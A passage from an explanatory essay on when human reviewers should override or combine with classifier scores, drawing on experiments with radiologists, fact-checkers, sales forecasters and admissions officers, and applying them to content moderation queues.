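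This doesn't show that the radiologists should have overridden the algorithms, because they also cleared 16%, 27% and 7% of the patients who did have a collapsed lung. The published rates are consistent with a group of 106 patients with the condition and 42 without. If so, the first radiologist disagreed with the algorithms 35 times and was right 18 times, the second was right in 20 of 49 cases, and the third in 8 of 15. None of them was right much more than 50% of the time, and the break-even rate for overriding is above 50% if missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm. The first radiologist's doubts were still informative, since they lowered the probability of a collapsed lung from about 72% to about 49%. That might justify a second look, but it hardly justifies sending the patient home.

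These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently, not from information the algorithms lacked. The algorithms were all in use by 2021, so a current model might make different mistakes. The result is best read as a demonstration of the method, which an organisation can apply to its current classifier.

In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. An algorithm using 33 features of each photograph was right 72% of the time, and the best group of human guessers 67%. The guesses still helped predict the outcome within every set of photographs that the algorithm could not distinguish. But the 33 features leave out most of what a photograph shows, so people had plenty left to notice. Reviewers can probably also notice much that is missed by a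 classifier that uses only an account's age and number of past violations, but less that is missed by one that processes everything the user has written.

When Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the method to the bleeding patients, it replaced the hundreds of tiny groups with seven. The doctors' decisions added information that no decision tree of up to three levels could extract from the nine items and the score. They were also informative among patients with the same score, and this held for most scores, including those just above and below the usual cut-off. This is encouraging for overrides near a threshold, where a reviewer needs the least evidence to justify one.

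### Radiologists with a patient's history and an AI prediction

A reviewer can have useful knowledge and still combine it badly with a score. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested radiologists on both points in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023). In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), an AI system's prediction, or both. The AI system was CheXpert, a 2019 research model that used only the image.

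Clinical history can clarify an ambiguous X-ray. A cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, and without one, cancer becomes more likely. For each patient and condition, the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. They measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from that average.

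Access to the history reduced this distance by 4%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Access to the AI prediction produced no significant improvement on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the prediction brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not simply ignored it. The average concealed opposing effects. The prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were rightly confident that a condition was absent.

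To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources, using a version of the odds rule:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI prediction's likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

For someone who combines the evidence correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what she has already seen. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. So if an AI prediction was ten times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, radiologists multiplied their odds by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this tendency to give the AI too little weight "automation neglect".

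The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues studied in theory. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and thinks a condition quite likely. The AI gives it 30%, which is well above the rate in the average patient, so she takes this as further support and raises her estimate. But the 30% already takes the shadow into account and is lower than her own estimate, so she should probably have lowered hers. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, though combining the two sources correctly would have lowered them.

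Double counting can push an estimate in the wrong direction, whereas underweighting the AI would only have reduced the benefit of seeing its predictions. By the researchers' calculation, double counting did this in 22.5% of assessments, leaving the radiologists further from the specialists' answer with the AI than without it. Similarly, a moderator who finds a post alarming and then sees a score of 0.6 may take it as confirmation, even though the score suggests that most of what alarmed her is common in harmless posts.

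The radiologists varied in how much they made these errors, and 48% of them improved with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite two later analyses of who benefits. Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve. Martin reported in 2026 that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A company that lets only its senior moderators override the score may therefore be using the wrong criterion.

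The measured value of clinical history may be too high. The specialists who set the correct answers had also read the history, so radiologists who saw it may have agreed with them more partly because they shared the same information, whether or not it brought them closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues found similar results with several other definitions of the correct answer, but all of them relied on human opinion.

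### Giving the information to the classifier

Even when reviewers have useful private information, they may not be the best people to apply it. CheXpert did not use clinical histories because of practical and legal obstacles. According to Agarwal and colleagues, someone has to check the text by hand to comply with American medical privacy law before developers can train on it. A hospital that solved this problem could train a model on the histories, and radiologists would lose part of their advantage.

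Platforms often have an easier time, because they already store the threads, account histories and earlier reports that their moderators consult. If reviewers do well in the matched-pair test and most of their good overrides depend on the thread, the company can add the thread to the classifier's inputs and run the test again. Adding the thread would help with every post, including the many that no reviewer sees. Reviewers who still pass the test must be using something else, and those who no longer pass should override less often.

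Reviewers will continue to have access to some information that a classifier lacks. Its training data cannot include an attack that happened after it was trained, and it cannot use a network owner's confirmation until someone asks for it.

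## Choosing which cases reach a reviewer and whether the score is shown

Even if reviewers know something useful, they have time for only some of a company's cases. Companies commonly choose these cases by setting two score thresholds. The system leaves up posts that score below the lower threshold and removes those that score above the upper one, and reviewers decide the posts in between. The system therefore decides the lowest- and highest-scoring posts without a reviewer, which European law may not allow if the decisions have serious effects.

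### Two thresholds and a review budget

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) treats the choice of thresholds as an optimisation problem. Each case has a calibrated score p, and the organisation can review at most B cases. It looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within that limit. The paper's main formula counts only the positive cases that the system or a reviewer identifies, so an organisation could maximise that number by flagging everything. The paper also suggests counting all correct decisions, which avoids this problem.

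If the system decides a case automatically by picking the likelier answer, it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so this is also the expected number of errors that a review prevents. Reviewing a case that scores 0.5 prevents 0.5 errors on average, while reviewing one that scores 0.95 prevents 0.05. The organisation should therefore start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards until the budget runs out.

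When one error does more harm than the other, the scores at which review is most useful change. The expected harm from automating a case is then the smaller of p × c_FN and (1 − p) × c_FP, which is greatest at the score where a single threshold would be set. For the company with a threshold of 0.80, removing a harmless post is four times as bad as missing a harmful one. If one missed post counts as one unit of harm, a perfect review avoids 0.8 units at a score of 0.80, 0.5 units at 0.50 and 0.2 units at 0.95. If the company has enough reviewers to check every post for which review avoids at least 0.4 units, it should set its thresholds at 0.40 and 0.90, and the Minecraft post, at 0.86, would reach a reviewer.

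In misuse review, the band can lie at very low scores. If missing an attempt to build a weapon is 99 times as bad as wrongly banning a user, reviews do the most good at a score of 0.01. Suppose 10,000 accounts have that score, so 100 of them are harmful. Banning them all means 9,900 wrongful bans, and ignoring them all does as much harm. Reviewers who catch 90 of the harmful accounts and wrongly ban 100 of the others reduce the harm to the equivalent of 1,090 wrongful bans, but 99% of the accounts they review would be harmless.

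Muric and Minton also simulated 10,000 cases, most of which scored near 0 or 1. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases found. With 20% of cases under review, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93, and reviewing more cases brought diminishing gains. They then used scores from their company's own system for matching database records, which are much closer to 0 or 1. F1 reached 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review and close to 0.99 with fewer than 5%. They had no correct answers to check against, so these last figures depend on the system's scores being calibrated.

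Sending more cases to reviewers almost inevitably brings diminishing returns, because each additional case is one the system was less likely to get wrong. With real reviewers, the returns can even become negative, since people sometimes overturn correct decisions.

### Where a person improves on the score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) measures V(x), the probability that a person who sees a calibrated score of x decides the case correctly. An automated decision that picks the likelier answer is correct with probability max(x, 1 − x). The organisation should automate cases where max(x, 1 − x) exceeds V(x) and send the rest to people.

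Suppose reviewers correctly judge 90% of posts that score 0.95 and 72% of posts that score 0.60. Removing every post that scores 0.95 is right 95% of the time, so reviewers would add five errors per 100 posts, and the company should remove these posts automatically. Removing every post that scores 0.60 is right only 60% of the time, so reviewers would prevent 12 errors per 100 posts. The company should send these posts to reviewers, even though reviewers judge them less accurately than the posts that score 0.95.

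A reviewer who combined the evidence perfectly would do at least as well as the score, because she could follow it whenever she had nothing better. If V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), reviewers' overrides at that score are right less than half the time, so they increase expected harm if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. If one is worse than the other, the organisation should count each type of reviewer error separately at each score and compare the expected harm.

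V(x) also determines whether reviewers should see the exact score. Suppose half the posts in a queue score 0.4 and half score 0.6. Reviewers who are told only that the average is 0.5 will be right with probability V(0.5). If they see the exact scores, their accuracy will be the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6), which is at least V(0.5) if V is convex (its graph curves upwards). V might not be convex if, for example, confident scores made reviewers read less carefully.

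This reasoning assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, not on how it is presented or how the system calculated it.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by asking people whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The scores came from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, which had no internet access in this experiment. The researchers converted its output into a calibrated probability that the statement was true. They recruited American adults online, gave them a link to a Google search, and paid them 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. Participants saw the correct answer after each statement.

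In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the score. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone. But they did much better than the model when the score was 0.5, judging 62% of those statements correctly, whereas automation would have been right half the time. They would have done better to follow the score when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

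The researchers used these results to design five policies. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each:

| Policy | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident scores; people see the score on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident scores; people do not see the score on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three score levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
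| People decide everything and see the exact score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without a score | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

(The averages count automated statements as taking no time.)

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, so people contributed something. It also beat letting people decide everything with the exact score in view by 2.6 points. Hiding the score on the uncertain statements lowered performance by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from choosing which statements people decided, rather than from showing them the score on those statements.

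Showing the score helped more when people had to decide every case. In that setting it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact number. A company whose reviewers must decide every case could therefore use a red, yellow and green display.

The first-stage measurements predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points. Measuring how well people do without the score would have been much less useful. It would have predicted that people shown the lowest of the three score levels would be right 61% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time.

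### Overconfidence, effort and better models

Participants were less accurate than the AI's high-confidence scores, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. In an analysis they had not registered in advance, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would raise it by 0.1 points.

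The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overestimate themselves but be more open to advice. If so, a moderation team may need to teach new reviewers to be less confident in their own judgment and experienced reviewers to trust the classifier more. The team could also exaggerate the scores to compensate for reviewers giving them too little weight, but reviewers might learn to discount them.

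Confident scores also made people work less. People spent about 40% less time on a statement that scored 1 than on one that scored 0.5. The effect on the quality of their own evidence was small overall. It was largest for statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false, where their evidence became about 3 percentage points less likely to support the right answer.

Human review improves accuracy less as models get better. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with internet access. Sol alone classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's score and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

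No participants worked with Sol, so the calculation assumes that people would respond to its scores as they did to the same scores from GPT-4o. The answer key is also imperfect. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous label. A predicted gain of a few tenths of a point from human help is therefore hard to distinguish from no gain.

### The wider record on people working with AI

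Earlier experiments had shown that people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of these experiments and compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Reviewing flagged cases is a decision task, and according to MIT Sloan (2024), where the research took place, combinations often fell short on decision tasks but showed more promise on creative ones.

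Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

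Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This seems to favour dividing cases between them over having both judge the same case, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the better results. AI agents also did most of the work of finding papers and extracting results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

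These averages may underrate what people can do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. The average g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), but only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them may explain the difference.

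The fact-checking experiment suggests that feedback alone does not stop people from departing from confident scores too often. Its participants did so even though they saw the correct answer after every statement, but they judged only 30 or 40 statements each. Moderators may judge thousands of posts but seldom get such feedback.

### When reviewers have private information

The fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not, but this gave them far less private information than a doctor can get by questioning a patient. Information like the doctor's raises V(x), and it can matter even at extreme scores, where the fact-checkers did worst. Suppose 100 posts score 0.95 on their wording alone, and five of them are harmless. A reviewer who reads the threads clears four of the five and wrongly clears one harmful post. She makes two errors, where following the score would make five. Her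 review prevents only three errors per 100 posts, so a company with few reviewers would probably do better to give her posts with scores nearer the middle.

A single V(x) for all posts could miss such an advantage. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can estimate V separately for cases with different recorded features. A platform might find that reviewers improve on a score of 0.95 in gaming forums but not elsewhere. Of the posts with that score, it could then send reviewers only those from gaming forums.

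V(x) may not be well defined if the reviewer and the classifier rely on the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer's own reading of a post always matches the classifier's score. When a post scores 0.5, she can't tell whether it is harmful and is right half the time. But if the display shows 0.5 because it averages posts that score 0 with posts that score 1, she can tell from her own reading which kind each post is. She is then always right, even though the displayed score is the same.

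This did little harm in the fact-checking experiment, where people's judgments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's among both true statements (0.13) and false ones (0.20). The judgments of a moderator and a classifier that read the same text are probably more correlated.

Amin and colleagues model the effect of such overlap on people who count shared evidence twice. When there is little overlap, showing them the AI's output always helps. With moderate overlap, showing the output of a weak system does harm, so the organisation should hide it until the system is good enough. With heavy overlap, showing it is never the best choice. People should decide alone until the system is better than they are, and after that the system should decide alone. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as a system improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same sources. A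 better text classifier would therefore not stop moderators from double counting.

This argument is theoretical, and nobody can tell how much overlap there is by looking at a moderation queue. The safest course is to measure V(x) both with and without the score visible, using the organisation's own reviewers with their usual access to threads and histories.

### Whether experienced reviewers respond to the score

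Showing the score sometimes changes very little. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment at a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the applicants.

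For each application, admissions officers saw one score from a randomly chosen model and did not know which model had produced it. The experiment therefore tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect decisions, not whether displaying uncertainty helps. Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores.

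Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But because only 4% of applicants get in, a one-point increase would still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not simply defer to the score, though it does not rule out a modest influence.

The officers could have produced this result by paying the score little attention, or by using it but discounting small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where to spend attention and applied no threshold to it. The officers also read recommendation letters, which the models did not use. Moderators who are given a score as a recommendation to remove a post, and have a minute to decide, would probably react to it more. The experiment can't show whether the score improved decisions, because there is no correct answer to check an admission decision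 against.

Showing people an AI system's confidence can help if that confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared systems that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AUC for this separation was 0.1 higher, joint accuracy relative to the better of the person and the AI was about 2 percentage points higher. If two classifiers are equally accurate, a company should therefore prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong.

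### Judging before or after seeing the score

If a reviewer records a judgment before seeing the score, the score cannot influence what she notices or how hard she looks. The organisation can then compare her independent judgment with later outcomes and use a formula to combine it with the score. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments often do better than either alone, unlike people who combine the two in their heads.

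One disadvantage is that reviewers spend time on cases that the score would have settled. People who overrate their own judgment may also be less willing to abandon it once they have written it down. Reviewers who know that a formula will use their answer also have a reason to distort it. A moderator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a threat is real might report 1% so that her view outweighs the score. Agarwal and colleagues left such designs out of their comparison partly for this reason.

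The best formula for combining the participants' stated probabilities with the AI's scores was right an estimated 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% achieved by automating the cases where the AI was confident and showing people the score on the rest. But the participants had already seen the score when they gave those probabilities, and judgments made without it might have added more.

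Whether reviewers see the score before or after they decide probably matters least for the uncertain cases that a two-threshold system sends to them. Reviewers learn little from a score close to the threshold, and the fact-checkers did almost as well without it. A company can hide the score on these cases until the reviewer has decided, and so get an independent record of the reviewer's judgment.

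A platform that hides the score should still tell reviewers how common harmful posts are in their queue. When Agarwal and colleagues hid the score, they told participants that 57% of the remaining statements were true. Without such a figure, moderators may assume that harmful posts are as rare in their queue as on the platform as a whole, and clear too many of them.

A very high or very low score is much more informative than one in the middle. If the law or company policy requires a person to decide cases with such scores too, the reviewer should see the score before making a final decision, even if she has already recorded her own view.

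## Starting from the score and departing only for a reason: the experiments

A reviewer who has seen the score can settle somewhere between it and her own view, or she can start from the score and move away from it only for a specific reason. Most of the experiments on this choice come from forecasting, especially sales forecasting, where people routinely change a computer's predictions and soon learn the actual sales.

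### Goodwin's three methods

Statistical sales forecasts extrapolate regular patterns, such as a rise every December. They go wrong when something irregular but foreseeable happens, such as a price cut planned for next month. A forecaster who knows about the price cut has private information and should adjust the forecast. But according to Goodwin (2000), earlier research had found that people adjusted forecasts inefficiently, making unnecessary changes to reliable ones and ignoring ones that would have been an ideal baseline.

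In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin tested three simple remedies in an experiment:

- Default: the statistical forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it.
- Recorded reason: the forecaster had to write down why she was changing the forecast.
- Adjustment: the forecaster said how much to add or subtract, instead of giving a new forecast.

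Making the statistical forecast the default and requiring a recorded reason for changing it both led people to make better use of the forecasts and improved accuracy. Asking for an adjustment was less successful. Goodwin's abstract gives the direction of these results but not their size, and it doesn't describe the participants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that requiring a stated reason can help, but not of how much improvement an organisation should expect.

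The stated-reason rule combines two methods that Goodwin tested separately, the default and the recorded reason. The default helped even though people didn't have to justify changing it. Perhaps a small obstacle is enough to stop people making changes they don't feel strongly about. It is less clear why asking for an adjustment worked less well, since an adjustment seems to be what someone with private information should supply.

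### Why averaging wastes private information

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people tend to average an algorithm's advice with their own estimate, which they call naive advice weighting. To see why this does harm, suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 60 units, and a reviewer's own estimates always run 10 too low. In some cases she has no information beyond what the algorithm uses, and in others she also knows of a promotion that will add 20 sales.

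| | True sales | Algorithm | Reviewer's own estimate | Average of the two | Algorithm plus private fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private information | 60 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Private fact worth +20 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 80 |

Averaging moves her too far from the algorithm when she has no private information, because it adds her bias to a forecast that was already right. It also moves her too little when she has a good reason to depart. If she knows about the promotion, averaging raises the forecast by only 5, although the promotion is worth 20.

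Different weights would not solve the problem. If she gives her own estimate a weight of w, her error is 10w without the private fact and 20 − 10w with it. The two errors always add up to 20, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

Averaging can also be worse than ignoring the reviewer. If she has a private fact in one case out of ten, averaging gives a mean error of 6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15), while the algorithm's is 2. In this example, averaging beats the algorithm only if she has a private fact in more than half of all cases.

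To add the private fact to the score, the reviewer has to estimate its effect, but even a poor estimate can improve the forecast. Adding anything between 0 and 40 to the algorithm's 60 brings the forecast closer to 80. She makes it worse only if she adjusts in the wrong direction or by more than twice the true effect.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They did tend to average. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and strayed too far when it was not, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

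Averaging the algorithm's estimate with the reviewer's can reduce error. If each typically misses by 10 units and their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by about 7. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which people's forecasts were more accurate on average after they saw advice, in every set of tasks. When two AI systems advised them, people kept about a third of the weight on their initial judgment. When they had one adviser, they moved 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's.

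Such figures cannot show whether people use their private information well. Someone who always moves 41% of the way towards the advice has the same average as someone who adopts it completely in 41% of cases and ignores it in the rest. The second person might be choosing those cases very well. And averaging cancels errors only when they are unrelated, which is less likely when a moderator and a classifier read the same post.

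### Adding only what the algorithm lacks

In a second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, knowing which features the algorithm considers reduced users' prediction error by 25%, because it helped them tell when and how to deviate. This also worked when the algorithm was a black box, so an organisation need not explain how its classifier combines the features. A moderation screen could say that the score reflects the text, the age of the account and earlier violations, but not the thread.

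Such a list will be less useful for a classifier that processes nearly everything the reviewer sees. It would mainly show her that she has little private information, which may still be worth knowing.

The third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop people averaging altogether. It encouraged them to deviate from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, as in the last column of the table, and prediction error fell by 34%. The abstract doesn't specify the comparison group for that figure, so we can't conclude that the intervention adds nine points to the 25% reduction from listing the features.

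A related theoretical paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, considers what to ask reviewers for when an algorithm uses their judgment as an input and makes the final forecast. It compares asking for a direct forecast with asking for a "private information adjustment", meaning how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information it has not used. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error.

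Suppose the reviewer values the promotion correctly at +20 but reads the past sales figures inconsistently, estimating ordinary sales at 50 one day and 70 another. Her direct forecasts are then 70 and 90. A system that receives only these forecasts can't separate the promotion's effect from her reading of the sales figures. If it asks only about the promotion, which she alone knows about, she answers +20 both times. If she had always been 10 too low, the system could have learned to add 10, and the choice of question would have mattered much less.

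This makes Goodwin's result for adjustments more puzzling. Perhaps his method changed the form of the answer but not the reasoning behind it. A forecaster who believes that sales will be 50 and sees a forecast of 60 can write "−10" as easily as "50". If she is asked about private information instead, she should adjust only for that information, and answer zero if she has none. Asking reviewers "How far would you move this score?" may therefore help little. It is probably better to ask "What do you know that the classifier didn't take into account, and how much does it matter?"

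If a formula combines the reviewer's judgment with the classifier's score, the reviewer no longer decides how much weight her judgment gets. Goodwin (2002), in *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, acknowledged the power of such mechanical methods but suggested that researchers concentrate on designing systems that help forecasters voluntarily integrate their judgment with statistical forecasts. That work is relevant to organisations that must leave the final decision to a person.

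### Large and small adjustments at four companies

Working forecasters have more experience than the participants in these experiments and face other pressures. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The food company's forecasters changed 91% of the computer's forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 to get through each week.

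Excluding the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, a modest gain that varied widely by type of adjustment. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) were more critical of small adjustments in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, finding that they often damaged accuracy.

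Fildes and Goodwin explain that making a large change takes courage, because a forecaster who doubles a forecast and is wrong will have to answer for it. She is therefore likely to do it only when she has reliable information. Many small changes seemed to serve only to show that the forecaster was doing her job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve the later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired.

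If that explanation is right, the size of an adjustment matters because it is a sign of good information. Telling forecasters to make larger adjustments would then do no good, but discouraging small ones would save time and lose little. Requiring a reason might work in the same way as the nerve needed to make a large adjustment, by discouraging changes that the forecaster wouldn't want to defend.

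Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward adjustments outside the retailer should have been downward. In the article's example, the computer forecasts 600 units, the forecaster raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, so the error grows from 20 to 70. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that banning upward adjustments would have improved the average percentage error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. But they chose that rule after seeing the results, and they don't recommend it for most companies. A moderation team may well be biased in one direction too, but it can't learn which direction from sales data.

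The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, rather than predicting sales, so they might raise a forecast of 500 to 550 even if they agreed that 500 was the most likely figure. In the same way, a moderator who agrees with the score but disagrees with the threshold can look like a poor forecaster.

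None of the four companies recorded the reasons for adjustments effectively, although 69% of companies in a separate survey claimed to record them. The four companies' adjustments therefore show roughly what people do when they can override freely. Fildes and Goodwin believe that recording every reason is the first step towards fewer changes in the wrong direction, but their data do not test this.

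The article also gives grounds for doubting that requiring reasons will be enough, since people can explain almost anything. It retells a story from the day in 2003 when news came of Saddam Hussein's capture. The price of US government bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and a financial news channel attributed both movements to the capture. Under the odds rule, a fact that would explain either outcome equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reviewer's judgment. A supervisor can check for this by asking whether the same reason could have supported the opposite decision. In corrections, officers have recorded reasons for overrides that still lowered accuracy.

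### Letting people change the forecast a little

An organisation could also limit how far people may move the score. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested such limits in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were paid according to how accurately they forecast students' scores on a standardised test, and they chose whether to use a statistical model or rely on their own forecasts. Far more chose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference to their choice, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

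The improvement came largely from people who would otherwise have rejected the model. Moderators usually can't opt out of a classifier, but they can stop paying attention to it. A little freedom to depart from its score might make that less likely.

A limit also blocks the most valuable corrections. If Meehl's sociologist could change the equation's 0.84 by no more than 0.10, he would still have to report 0.74 after learning about the hip cast. The same problem arises in the sales example, where a reviewer who may move the forecast by 5 units towards her own estimate will give 55 without private information and 65 with it, the same results as averaging. The closest equivalent for yes-or-no decisions is to permit overrides only when the score is near the threshold, but this would also prevent a reviewer from correcting the rare case like the hip cast that scores 0.99.

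### A randomised trial of written reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) is a more recent test of written reasons, run with students in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, returned eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four flawed by design. One flawed suggestion, for example, offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. The main comparison was between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion separately and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

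| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The difference for flawed suggestions was large and statistically significant, while the small difference for sound ones could be due to chance. So the students who wrote reasons got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious of everything. Deciding on each suggestion separately seems to have achieved little without the reasons. In a third group, which could accept everything with one choice, 32% did so, about the same share as among students who decided one by one.

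Many of the written reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some who rejected them repeated the same phrase every time. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory said it was factually wrong. Another 18 objected only that it didn't fit their argument or contradicted it. Those 18 made the right decision, but they might have accepted an equally false theory that supported their argument.

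Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad.

Half the suggestions were flawed, a much higher share than a good classifier would get wrong. If only 5% had been flawed and the effect had stayed the same, written reasons would have stopped 12 more flawed suggestions per 1,000 decisions. At roughly 22 extra seconds per decision, those 1,000 decisions would take about six more hours, or half an hour for each additional error caught. A company might readily accept that extra time in cases that could end in a permanent ban, but probably not for every rude comment.

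The trial also required students to justify both accepting and rejecting a suggestion, so neither choice let them avoid writing. But under the stated-reason rule, a reviewer who follows the score writes nothing. This gives a tired moderator a motive to agree with the classifier, which could make automation bias worse.

The better design therefore depends on the mistake reviewers already make. The forecasters in the research behind Goodwin's experiment changed reliable forecasts too often, and a small obstacle to changing them helped. A team whose overrides mostly fall short of the break-even rate resembles them. The students accepted flawed advice too often, and having to justify acceptance as well as rejection helped. A team that approves nearly everything, including obvious errors, resembles the students, and asking it for reasons only when it disagrees would probably do harm.

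### From sales forecasts to yes-or-no decisions

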